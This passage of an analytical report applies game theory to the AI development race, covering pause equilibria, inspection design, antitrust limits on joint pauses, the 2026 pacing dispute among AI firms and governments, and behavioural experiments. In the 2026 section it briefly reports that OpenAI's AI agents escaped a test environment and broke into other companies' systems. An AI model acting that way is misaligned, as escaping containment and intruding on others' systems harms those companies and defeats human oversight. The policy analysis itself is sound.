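The percentages in the table are low because racing is nearly worthless in the example, so they should not reassure anyone. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, and the delay is 2, both firms race to ruin in every equilibrium unless trust is at least 38 per cent.

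### Slowing down and speeding up again

In reality, a company that stops training larger models can start again. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the upper bound no longer applies if stopping is reversible. Threats to resume could then keep a race going past that bound or make both firms stop well before it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh finished less than two months later, allows firms to change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is danger only while the leading technology is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

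A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. In the simplest case, the hazard is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms prefer joint racing to joint pacing, and no equilibrium keeps them permanently at the speed of safety. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these values, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

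When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, with g at 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger, partly because firms lose less growth by keeping pace with it.

In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger. The threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a firm that races. But unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each round starts afresh, a firm that cheats for a while keeps its lead after its rival notices, so retaliation cannot undo the gain.

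To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each company hides a new model for a fixed period before releasing it. With the values above and a discount rate of 3 (used in one of the paper's illustrations), the longest period that still allows pacing is 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8, and 0.61 at 0.9. No period is short enough at a hazard below 0.5, and any period works at 1 or above. Transparency about unreleased models therefore matters most when the hazard is moderate.

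The paper suggests that companies could shorten the hidden period by admitting an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation such as METR that tracks research inside the company. This is a useful argument for such arrangements, but it assumes that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. Both assumptions are doubtful. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and the METR report that the paper cites on hidden capabilities is about risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

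### A catastrophe that cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a race between two players that continues however great the danger. Each player decides when to deploy a finished AI system. In the strictest case, the first to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer equally if it isn't.

Suppose the system is safe with probability 0.8. Deploying it reduces the deployer's payoff by 1, and a safe system is worth 10 to whoever deploys it. Each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. A player that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13. If its rival deploys first, it can expect −20. Going first is better because the expected loss of 20 from a catastrophe is the same either way, but it still carries a large expected loss.

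Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a player expects a loss from deploying but still prefers that to letting its rival deploy. With these numbers, the region runs from 1.25 to 26.25. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the upper end rises to 251.25 and the lower end stays the same. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

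The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. Each would then get 0, which is much better than −13, so a player who expects its rival to wait should wait too. Throughout the suicide region, the game resembles a stag hunt. Tan's mathematics shows why a player would rush if it expected its rival to rush, but not why it would expect that.

Tan partly anticipates this objection. Tan contrasts the paper's model with the one by Abraham and colleagues, which describes players before a race begins. Tan's model concerns a race already under way, where the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". That may be true of some races, but it is an assumption. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms in the middle of a race do stop, because each can see the other stop. They also stop sooner when the hazard is greater, so a warning shot that revealed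 a greater hazard would help.

Tan's model includes a prize that fluctuates over time, but its thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, as the paper acknowledges. Neither player can respond to what the other has done, so the model excludes retaliation and reassurance.

Tan also identifies a danger that does not appear in the other models. If each player thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, each has an extra reason to hurry. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a player who rates its own system as 80 per cent safe and its rival's as 79 per cent safe would deploy first for any prize above zero. This motive grows with the size of the catastrophe, but it too disappears if the rival is not going to deploy.

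### Knowing how capable a rival is

A state or company can see that a rival has stopped without knowing how far it has got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use his remark in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* to illustrate how uncertainty about a rival's progress can drive a race.

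Their article is the published version of the 2022 draft on the Armstrong model. Its central quantity, m, measures how decisive a lead is. If a state leads its rival by d, after subtracting what each gives up for safety, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)). A lead of 0.2 gives it a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and 88 per cent when m is 10. As in the draft, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is high.

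Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is likely to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search widely for an idea that works. So publishing each side's capabilities could intensify the AI race if progress comes mostly from applying known methods on a larger scale, but is more likely to calm it if progress depends on new ideas. The article doesn't estimate m for AI, and people in the field disagree about which description is right.

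The size of the gap also affects what rivals can agree on. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as nuclear powers help other states with civilian nuclear energy. The bargain can be self-enforcing, because the laggard can go back to racing if the leader stops sharing. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small, because a laggard far behind poses no threat and one close behind presumably has too good a chance of winning to stop racing.

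Tan warns that transparency could also cause a "breakout" near the end of a race, when a laggard sees that the leader is about to finish and rushes out an unsafe system. This risk may depend on how hostile the two sides are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, finds that if they are only moderately adversarial, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

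### What inspectors would need to find out

For people designing inspections, the most useful distinction in these models is between compliance and capability. If an inspector reports only whether a company has kept to an agreed limit, its rival learns enough to be reassured or to retaliate. Also reporting how close the company is to a breakthrough may start a sprint if small leads are decisive. Where possible, an agreement could have inspectors publish their findings on compliance and keep those on capability confidential. That would be difficult if the limit were itself a level of capability, because a report of compliance would then reveal something about how advanced the company was.

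The order in which companies stop also matters. The trust model suggests that a pause on a fixed date could fail because each side would wait for the other to stop. A modest improvement in monitoring might make this worse. The parties could avoid the problem if one agreed to stop first under very close observation, or if each handed something valuable, such as control of its computing hardware, to a third party before the date. Neither model covers such a handover, and the company that stopped first would still need to believe that its rival would follow.

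False alarms are a harder problem. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, news that a rival has stopped or cheated may come late but is never wrong. Real inspectors will sometimes mistake an ordinary computing job for a forbidden training run. If two firms follow a grim trigger and there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round, their pause will last 20 rounds on average, even if neither ever cheats. A milder response, such as racing for a few rounds and then returning to the pause, would survive mistakes better but deter cheating less.

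The models cannot be used to calculate how quickly, in weeks or months, detection must happen. *Racing to Ruin* takes speed of detection and trust as inputs, and uses illustrative values for both, not measurements. Detection speed could be estimated by having a team try to hide a large training run from inspectors and recording how long the inspectors take to find it. Trust is much harder to estimate because it concerns what one company's leaders believe about another's, and both groups have reasons to misstate their beliefs.

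## Who decides and what they are able to do

So far, firms A and B have each had one set of payoffs and a choice between two actions, race and pause. The analyst makes both of these simplifications before doing any mathematics. When the heads of several AI companies said in 2026 that they wanted to slow down, much of the argument that followed was about who could make that decision and which ways of slowing down were available to them.

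### Treating a government as one person

The unitary-actor assumption treats a state or company as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. Abraham and colleagues make this assumption explicitly in their RAND model of two countries. They leave out the tactics of individual firms and assume that each government sets priorities that guide its companies' choices.

Modellers treat each side as a single player mainly to keep the game small. Two players with two actions each produce four outcomes, so the modeller has to supply eight payoffs. If each side instead consists of three groups, each choosing between two actions, there are 64 outcomes and 384 payoffs, few of which anyone could estimate.

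The assumption is harmless if the people who control a decision rank its outcomes the same way and stay in control throughout the period the model covers. One minister may want to race for military reasons and another for commercial ones, but a single set of payoffs can describe both if they rank the outcomes the same way and would accept the same gambles. The assumption is also harmless if one person can overrule everyone else.

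Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, published as an article in 1969 and as the book *Essence of Decision* in 1971, is the best-known case against the assumption that each government acts like a rational individual. Allison set two other explanations beside that one. His organisational model treats what a government does as the output of large organisations following their routines. Soviet troops laid out the missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home and made little effort to hide them, so American analysts recognised the sites in aerial photographs. That is hard to explain as the choice of a single decision-maker who wanted secrecy, but it makes sense if the construction units did what they always did.

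In Allison's bureaucratic model, a decision comes out of bargaining among officials whose views depend partly on the posts they hold, and it may be one that none of them wanted. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that a president chooses most of those officials and can overrule them, so blaming the bureaucracy excuses the person in charge. His objection is strong for a crisis that has the president's full attention, but weaker for a technical matter that agencies handle for months before it reaches the president.

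Robert Putnam's 1988 article on two-level games adds domestic approval to bargaining between leaders. Leaders negotiate with each other, and each then needs the consent of a legislature, ministries or interest groups at home. Putnam called the set of deals that would get this consent a country's win-set. An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose two governments, A and B, are negotiating the length of a joint pause. Domestic groups in A will accept anything up to 8 months. Those in B will reject anything under 6, because they think a shorter pause isn't worth admitting inspectors. The leaders can then agree on any length between 6 and 8 months. If A's legislature lowers its limit to 5, no deal is possible, even if both leaders personally want a year. If it lowers the limit only to 6, they can still agree, and A gets the shortest pause that B will accept.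 Opposition at home can therefore strengthen a negotiator, up to the point where it makes agreement impossible.

Putnam also distinguished a leader who breaks an agreement on purpose from one who cannot get it approved. The other side may be unable to tell which has happened. Under a grim trigger, in which one violation ends the pause for good, a failed vote in one legislature would restart the race just as deliberate cheating would.

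Divisions at home can also make a deal possible. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its domestic oil prices rise. Putnam argued that neither government would have done so without foreign pressure, but that the pressure worked only because a faction inside each government already wanted the policy. An analyst who modelled each government as a single player opposed to the change would not have predicted the deal.

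### When a group has no single ranking

Some groups cannot be described by any payoff function. For example, a company might have three equally powerful factions that choose between racing, slowing down a little and pausing.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Race | Slow | Pause |
| Safety | Slow | Pause | Race |
| Strategy | Pause | Race | Slow |

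The strategy faction ranks slowing down last because it thinks a partial slowdown would give up the company's lead without gaining enough time. This view is plausible. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

If the factions vote on two options at a time, the company prefers racing to slowing (by the votes of sales and strategy), slowing to pausing (sales and safety), and pausing to racing (safety and strategy). No set of payoffs for the three options can represent these preferences, because the payoff from racing would have to be higher than itself. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

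Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results. If the first vote is between slowing and pausing, slowing wins and then loses to racing. If the first vote is between racing and slowing, racing wins and then loses to pausing. A rival that tried to infer the company's payoffs from its behaviour would be misled, because the company could reverse its policy without anyone in it changing their mind.

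If the factions differ only in how much caution they want, everyone ranks the options by their distance from a favourite point on one scale, and nobody puts the middle option last. The median faction's favourite then beats every alternative, so there is no cycle, and a modeller can often treat the group as one player with that faction's preferences. Cycles can arise when some members rank half a slowdown below both a full slowdown and none.

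### The dispute over pacing in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. Altman, its chief executive, later said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*. Of its 1,134 signatories that day, 267 were anonymous, which suggests that some of them thought signing could harm them.

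But the letter is only weak evidence of a split between staff and management. It made its request to Washington, some of the signatories were senior executives, and OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed it as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both companies, is a clearer example of such a split. He left Anthropic before his stock options vested, and on 8 September he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", in a post quoted in Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*.

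Four days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Each company would give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models, so his proposal was neither "race" nor "pause" as the table defines them.

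Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed on the need for a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need government support, possibly including waivers of competition law, but Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but wanted to prevent a few organisations from controlling the technology.

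Other companies opposed the plan. World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, a Chinese-language editorial whose title refers to AI's prisoner's dilemma, argues that Nvidia, which supplies much of the industry's hardware, and Meta, which has not broken into the top three developers, objected out of self-interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the opposite accusation, that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from new competitors. On either account, the value of a joint pause differs between companies, whereas the running example sets it at 0 for all of them. It may be more than 0 for a leader whose position the pause preserves, and less than 0 for a company trying to catch up or selling chips to all the others.

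The United States had no single position either. President Trump insisted that the country could not stop without handing its lead to China. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and accused them of wanting to form a cartel. Sacks was worried about the favours the companies might get in return for slowing down, whereas Trump saw danger in any slowdown.

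On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal safety controls and outside audits. The next day the Federal Trade Commission, a competition and consumer protection agency, disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the investigation had been under way for weeks. The timing may have been a coincidence, but the two events show how hard it is to assign "the United States" a single payoff from the companies' cooperation.

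According to World Journal, China's leaders publicly rejected the slowdown as a stalling tactic by American companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper Global Times calling the slowdown an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Yet in July, Xi Jinping had warned of AI escaping control and called for international rules. China's leaders may disagree among themselves, or they may fear losing control of AI and still distrust a remedy designed by their rivals. Outsiders have little evidence to tell which. Washington and Beijing agreed that autumn to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, although neither had accepted a slowdown.

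On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation to slow development instead. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also introduced a 14-day wait before using any newly trained model to research the capabilities of the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A day later, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate with China, because he thought making the risk very small would take many years. People who all say they favour slowing down may thus rank "slow" and "pause" in opposite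 orders.

These events are evidence against the assumption that companies follow national priorities. Anthropic's six-week delay is small, but the company chose it while the President opposed slowing down. In a model with one American player, this would have to count as a decision by the United States.

### Legal limits on a joint pause

In the two-by-two table, a joint pause is the same outcome whether the firms agreed on it or each decided alone. Under American law, that difference may determine whether the pause is legal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including plain agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a court might treat a joint pause as one of these.

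A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe triple damages, and state attorneys general may sue even if federal officials choose not to.

Felstead's most important point for game theory is that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defecting) also help to prove an illegal agreement. Repeated-game models depend on several of these features. A firm may lawfully decide by itself to keep pausing for as long as its rivals do, which is all a grim trigger requires. But firms that are afraid to talk to each other will find it harder to settle what counts as a pause or to clear up a false alarm.

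Current and former officials are less worried. In Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to exclude competitors. The article also notes that existing guidance on sharing cyber-threat information does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a pause would need.

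An agreement's legal risk also depends on its wording. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it doesn't restrain speed. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether they needed one. Felstead points out that a law requiring every developer to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring by doing so.

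### Money, machines, elections and inspectors

Investors restrict what a chief executive can do. World Journal reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that the stock market fell sharply after the calls to slow down. A company about to sell shares has an unusually strong reason to show rapid growth, so it may be most tempted to race just before the listing. But investors don't always favour speed. Sacks argued that the companies already have a commercial reason for caution, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and their customers want reliable products.

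Chips and electricity limit how fast anyone can race. If a firm already uses all the computing power it can get, choosing "race" adds little speed, so the temptation payoff is lower than in a model without that limit. Other parties may control the limit. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If these restrictions work, the US government partly decides how fast Chinese laboratories can go.

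Elections limit how long a promise lasts. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, suppose each round is a year and an election at the end of this year may end the pause for good. A government that races now gains 1 this year, but loses 1 in every later year in which the pause would have survived. If it gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, it should keep pausing as long as the pause has more than an 11 per cent chance of surviving the election. If it gives each year only 0.6 times the weight of the year before, the chance has to be above 67 per cent. An election therefore seriously threatens an agreement if either government thinks mainly about the next vote, but not if both are patient.

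The congressional calendar also delays legislation. Amodei published his outline for a law a few weeks after the midterm elections of November 2026, before the new Congress met.

A government can punish cheating only if it can detect it. According to Felstead, Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous. AI Central reports that the September accord called for outside auditors but named none and set no deadlines. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The American Conservative reports that one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, will receive $1 billion from Anthropic over five years. This arrangement may be the quickest way to build the necessary expertise, but a rival would have reason to question the independence of an inspector paid by the company it inspects. Game-theoretic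 models in which violations come to light after some delay assume that a competent and trusted inspector exists.

### The price of a more realistic model

Modellers can fairly reply that anyone who thinks a constraint matters can add it to the model. The legal risk is easy to add to the running example. When p is 12 per cent, racing against a paused rival is worth −0.2 and a joint pause is worth 0, so the game is a stag hunt. Suppose courts penalise firms for pausing jointly, and the expected penalty is 0.3. The joint pause is then worth −0.3, which is less than the −0.2 from racing against a paused rival, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

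But suppose the courts penalise signing, whether or not the firms keep their word. The penalty then lowers the payoffs from complying and breaking the agreement equally, so it affects the decision to sign but not the decision to comply. If the alternative is a race, worth −1.08 to each firm, signing a pause that both will keep is worthwhile for any expected penalty below 1.08. The threshold therefore changes from 0.2 to 1.08 depending on which act is illegal, and to represent this legal distinction, the modeller has to add a stage at which the firms sign.

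Abraham and colleagues added interim income from AI in the second version of their model. This required five more quantities: the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and a return for each of the four combinations of restraint and acceleration. Suppose acceleration brings a country an advantage worth 2 at a cost of 1, which makes the original game a prisoner's dilemma. If there is an 80 per cent chance in each round that AGI does not arrive, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint once it earns 0.25 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to earn 1 more per round.

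This addition improves our understanding of the dilemma by identifying a way out that the first version could not include. However, the report has no measurements for any of the five quantities, and each addition of this kind makes it harder for readers to see which number produced the result.

### When to split a player in two

An analyst can reasonably split a player in two if its parts rank the outcomes differently and each part can change the outcome without the other's consent. If the parts disagree but only one can act, the model needs only that part's payoffs. If both can act but want the same thing, they can be modeled as one player.

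By this test, a model of an agreement between American companies should separate the White House from the people who could take the companies to court, because a friendly president cannot promise that a state attorney general won't sue. A model of a race between the United States and China should separate the US government from the leading American companies, since they have disagreed about slowing down and each partly controls how fast the country moves. Most employees do not yet pass the test. Coxon's resignation drew a great deal of attention, but no company stopped training because of it. That would change if enough of the few people who can run a large training project jointly refused to.

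The analyst should then solve the game with and without splitting the player. If the answer is the same, the simpler version is better. If it differs, the analyst has found a disagreement that could decide the outcome, and can look for evidence about it.

That evidence is easier to find for some players than for others. American executives and officials argue in public, while disagreements inside the Chinese government mostly stay hidden. An analyst who splits only the players with visible disagreements will model a divided America facing a united China, and may wrongly conclude that nobody in Beijing would welcome a deal. When the evidence is missing, it is better to run the model once with a united China and once with a divided one, and to report whether the advice changes.

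## Whether people choose as the models assume

An analyst who has specified the players and their payoffs must also specify how the players choose. Game theorists usually assume that players are rational, which combines three claims. Each player takes the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about how likely the other players are to take each action. Rationality is also common knowledge, so each player can work out what the others will conclude. The first claim can hold without the second, since a chief executive could maximise her expected payoff given her beliefs and still be badly wrong about her rival.

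Models differ in how much rationality they assume. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma requires only that each firm maximises its own payoff. In a stag hunt, two firms can both do this, and both know that the other does, yet one may pause because it expects the other to pause, while the other races because it expects a race. Fudenberg and Koh's proof that watchful firms stop at an upper bound also requires each firm to believe that the other will respond rationally to what it sees.

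In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) measured how far people's belief in one another's rationality extends. In her games, the players formed a ring, and each player's payoff depended on their own choice and their neighbour's. One player had an action that was best whatever the neighbour did, so that player only had to be rational to choose it. The next player had to believe that the first would choose it, the one after that had to expect the second to reason this way, and so on. Kneeland found that 93 per cent of participants were rational, but only 71 per cent also believed that others were. The share fell to 44 per cent with another step of belief and to 22 per cent with one more.

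If two of these people were paired at random, there would be a 50 per cent chance that both were rational and believed others were too. The chance that both also believed that others held this belief would be 19 per cent, and common knowledge of rationality requires the chain of beliefs to continue without end. People who stop early are not necessarily bad at reasoning, because they may be able to follow a longer chain but doubt that others can.

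### A race played for points

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a game much closer to the models of AI strategy. Han had also worked on the earlier model in which safe and unsafe development spread by imitation. The researchers recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to play a company "competing for technological supremacy".

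In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a player 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved a player 1.5 steps. A race had at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. Players also earned points each round: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and, if they chose differently, 2.4 for the player who chose Unsafe and 0.6 for the player who chose Safe.

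At the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything, while losers faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version. When it was 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

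The table gives the average total, calculated from the paper's formulas, for players who stick to one action. The last column gives the share of participants' choices from the second round on that were Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
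| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

With these two strategies, the game is a deadlock when the maximum risk is 10 per cent and a stag hunt when it is 60 or 90 per cent. At 60 per cent, a player should choose Safe only if at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will too, but at 90 per cent, being 3 per cent sure is enough. Fernández Domingos and Han also considered two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With all four strategies available, equilibrium players would always choose Unsafe at 10 and 60 per cent and never choose it at 90 per cent.

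Participants did not choose this way. Before collecting data, the researchers had registered a prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but there was no significant difference. They had also registered a prediction that people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, and this prediction failed too.

The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. The higher rate of Unsafe choices in that version is weak evidence that people respond to risk. The difference was only just significant, and it disappeared in regressions that controlled for participants' characteristics. In addition, 69 per cent of the participants in the 10 per cent version were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version.

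### What seemed to drive unsafe choices

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had played Unsafe. This fits earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which many people copied the other player's last move.

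However, the link was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to the rival may therefore come from pairs in which both people preferred Unsafe from the start.

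The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is even more fragile. In the fullest regression, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction. The effect of being behind was also significant only when the regression included each player's first move. It is hard to tell whether being behind causes recklessness, partly because people who often choose Unsafe tend to be ahead as a result.

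Fernández Domingos and Han state that they had not registered these patterns in advance, and that their regressions do not show that one round's move causes the next. They add that the race was short and simple, that their model allows only a few fixed strategies, and that each player risked only their own earnings. People had a rival to beat in every version, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition. Measuring that would require comparing them with people who develop the technology alone or have less to gain from winning.

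The imitation model reproduces the broad pattern of the results, but only with a lot of randomness. In the best-fitting version, when a player compares two strategies and one earns 50 points more, the player adopts it only 62 per cent of the time. A model this random must predict rates not far from one half, so the good fit isn't strong support for imitation as the explanation.

The experiment is a poor guide to how companies behave. Participants had a fixed payment of £2 and a bonus of at most £5 at stake. They could see their exact risk on the screen, which no AI company can. Most importantly, a player could avoid the setback by losing, whereas in the running example a disaster ruins both firms whoever builds the system. But the experiment does show that people can stay far from equilibrium even with simple rules, a known risk and feedback after every round. An analyst who expects companies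 to play an equilibrium therefore needs some reason to think that they would come closer to it than the participants did.

### Counting the steps of reasoning

One way to repair the models is to let players maximise but limit how many steps ahead they think. In the standard illustration, a guessing game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize.

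In one guessing game, players pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason this way picks 22, and one more step leads to 15. If rationality is common knowledge, this reasoning continues indefinitely and everyone picks 0, the only equilibrium. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with groups of 15 to 18 people and found that their first guesses were mostly consistent with one or two steps of reasoning.

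Economists call this approach level-k thinking. A level-0 player doesn't reason about others, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong assume instead that players expect a mixture of all the lower levels, so a level-2 player in the guessing game picks about 27 rather than 22. They found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits the data from many games. In the guessing game, that average implies a mean guess of about 33, so the winning number is about 22 and a player who enters 0, the equilibrium guess, loses.

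Applied to firms A and B, this approach selects one of the stag hunt's two equilibria. With the stakes used earlier and a catastrophe probability of 20 per cent, a joint pause is worth 0 to each firm and a joint race is worth −1.8. A firm that races alone gets −1.0 and its rival gets −2.6. If a level-1 firm expects its rival to choose by tossing a coin, pausing is worth −1.3 and racing −1.4, so the firm pauses. A level-2 firm expects this and pauses too, as do firms at every higher level. If the probability is 12 per cent, a level-1 firm races and firms at all higher levels do the same. By this report's calculation, firms switch from racing to pausing at about 18 per cent, although a joint pause is an equilibrium at any probability above 10 per cent.

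That prediction depends heavily on the coin toss. If everyone's first thought is that the rival will race, firms at level 1 and above race at any p. If the first thought is that the rival will pause, those firms all pause whenever p is above 10 per cent. The model replaces an unanswered question about equilibria with one about people's unreflective expectations, which researchers can at least study by asking people.

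### When the size of a payoff matters

People also depart from equilibrium for reasons other than limited reasoning. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, studied ten types of game that people played only once. In one version of each game, the "treasure", behaviour was close to equilibrium. When they changed the payoffs, behaviour moved far from what the theory predicted.

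In one of the games, two travellers separately claim between 180 and 300 cents for lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever claimed more also pays the other a bonus. Each traveller therefore wants to claim just below the other, and in equilibrium both claim 180, whether the bonus is large or small. About four in five people did claim 180 when the bonus was 180 cents, but about the same share claimed the maximum of 300 when it was 5 cents.

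The prisoner's dilemma in AI strategy has the same feature. In theory, a firm races if the temptation payoff exceeds the reward for a joint pause by any amount. But people seem to care how much they would gain, and they may not undercut a rival for a trivial advantage.

Another of the ten was matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. If an experimenter greatly increases one player's reward for a particular match, that player should in theory still choose each option half the time, and only the opponent's choices should change. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, nearly everyone in that player's role chose the option with the bigger reward. But *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* reports behaviour much closer to equilibrium, with participants not strongly favouring their own bigger reward. Those with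 formal training in game theory came closer to the predicted mixture in one of the two roles.

The same article lists other explanations for the contradictions Goeree and Holt found. People may care what the other player gets, or they may dislike being unsure what that player will do. Neither is a mistake in reasoning. A dislike of seeing a rival win, for example, belongs in the payoffs.

### Choosing the better option more often

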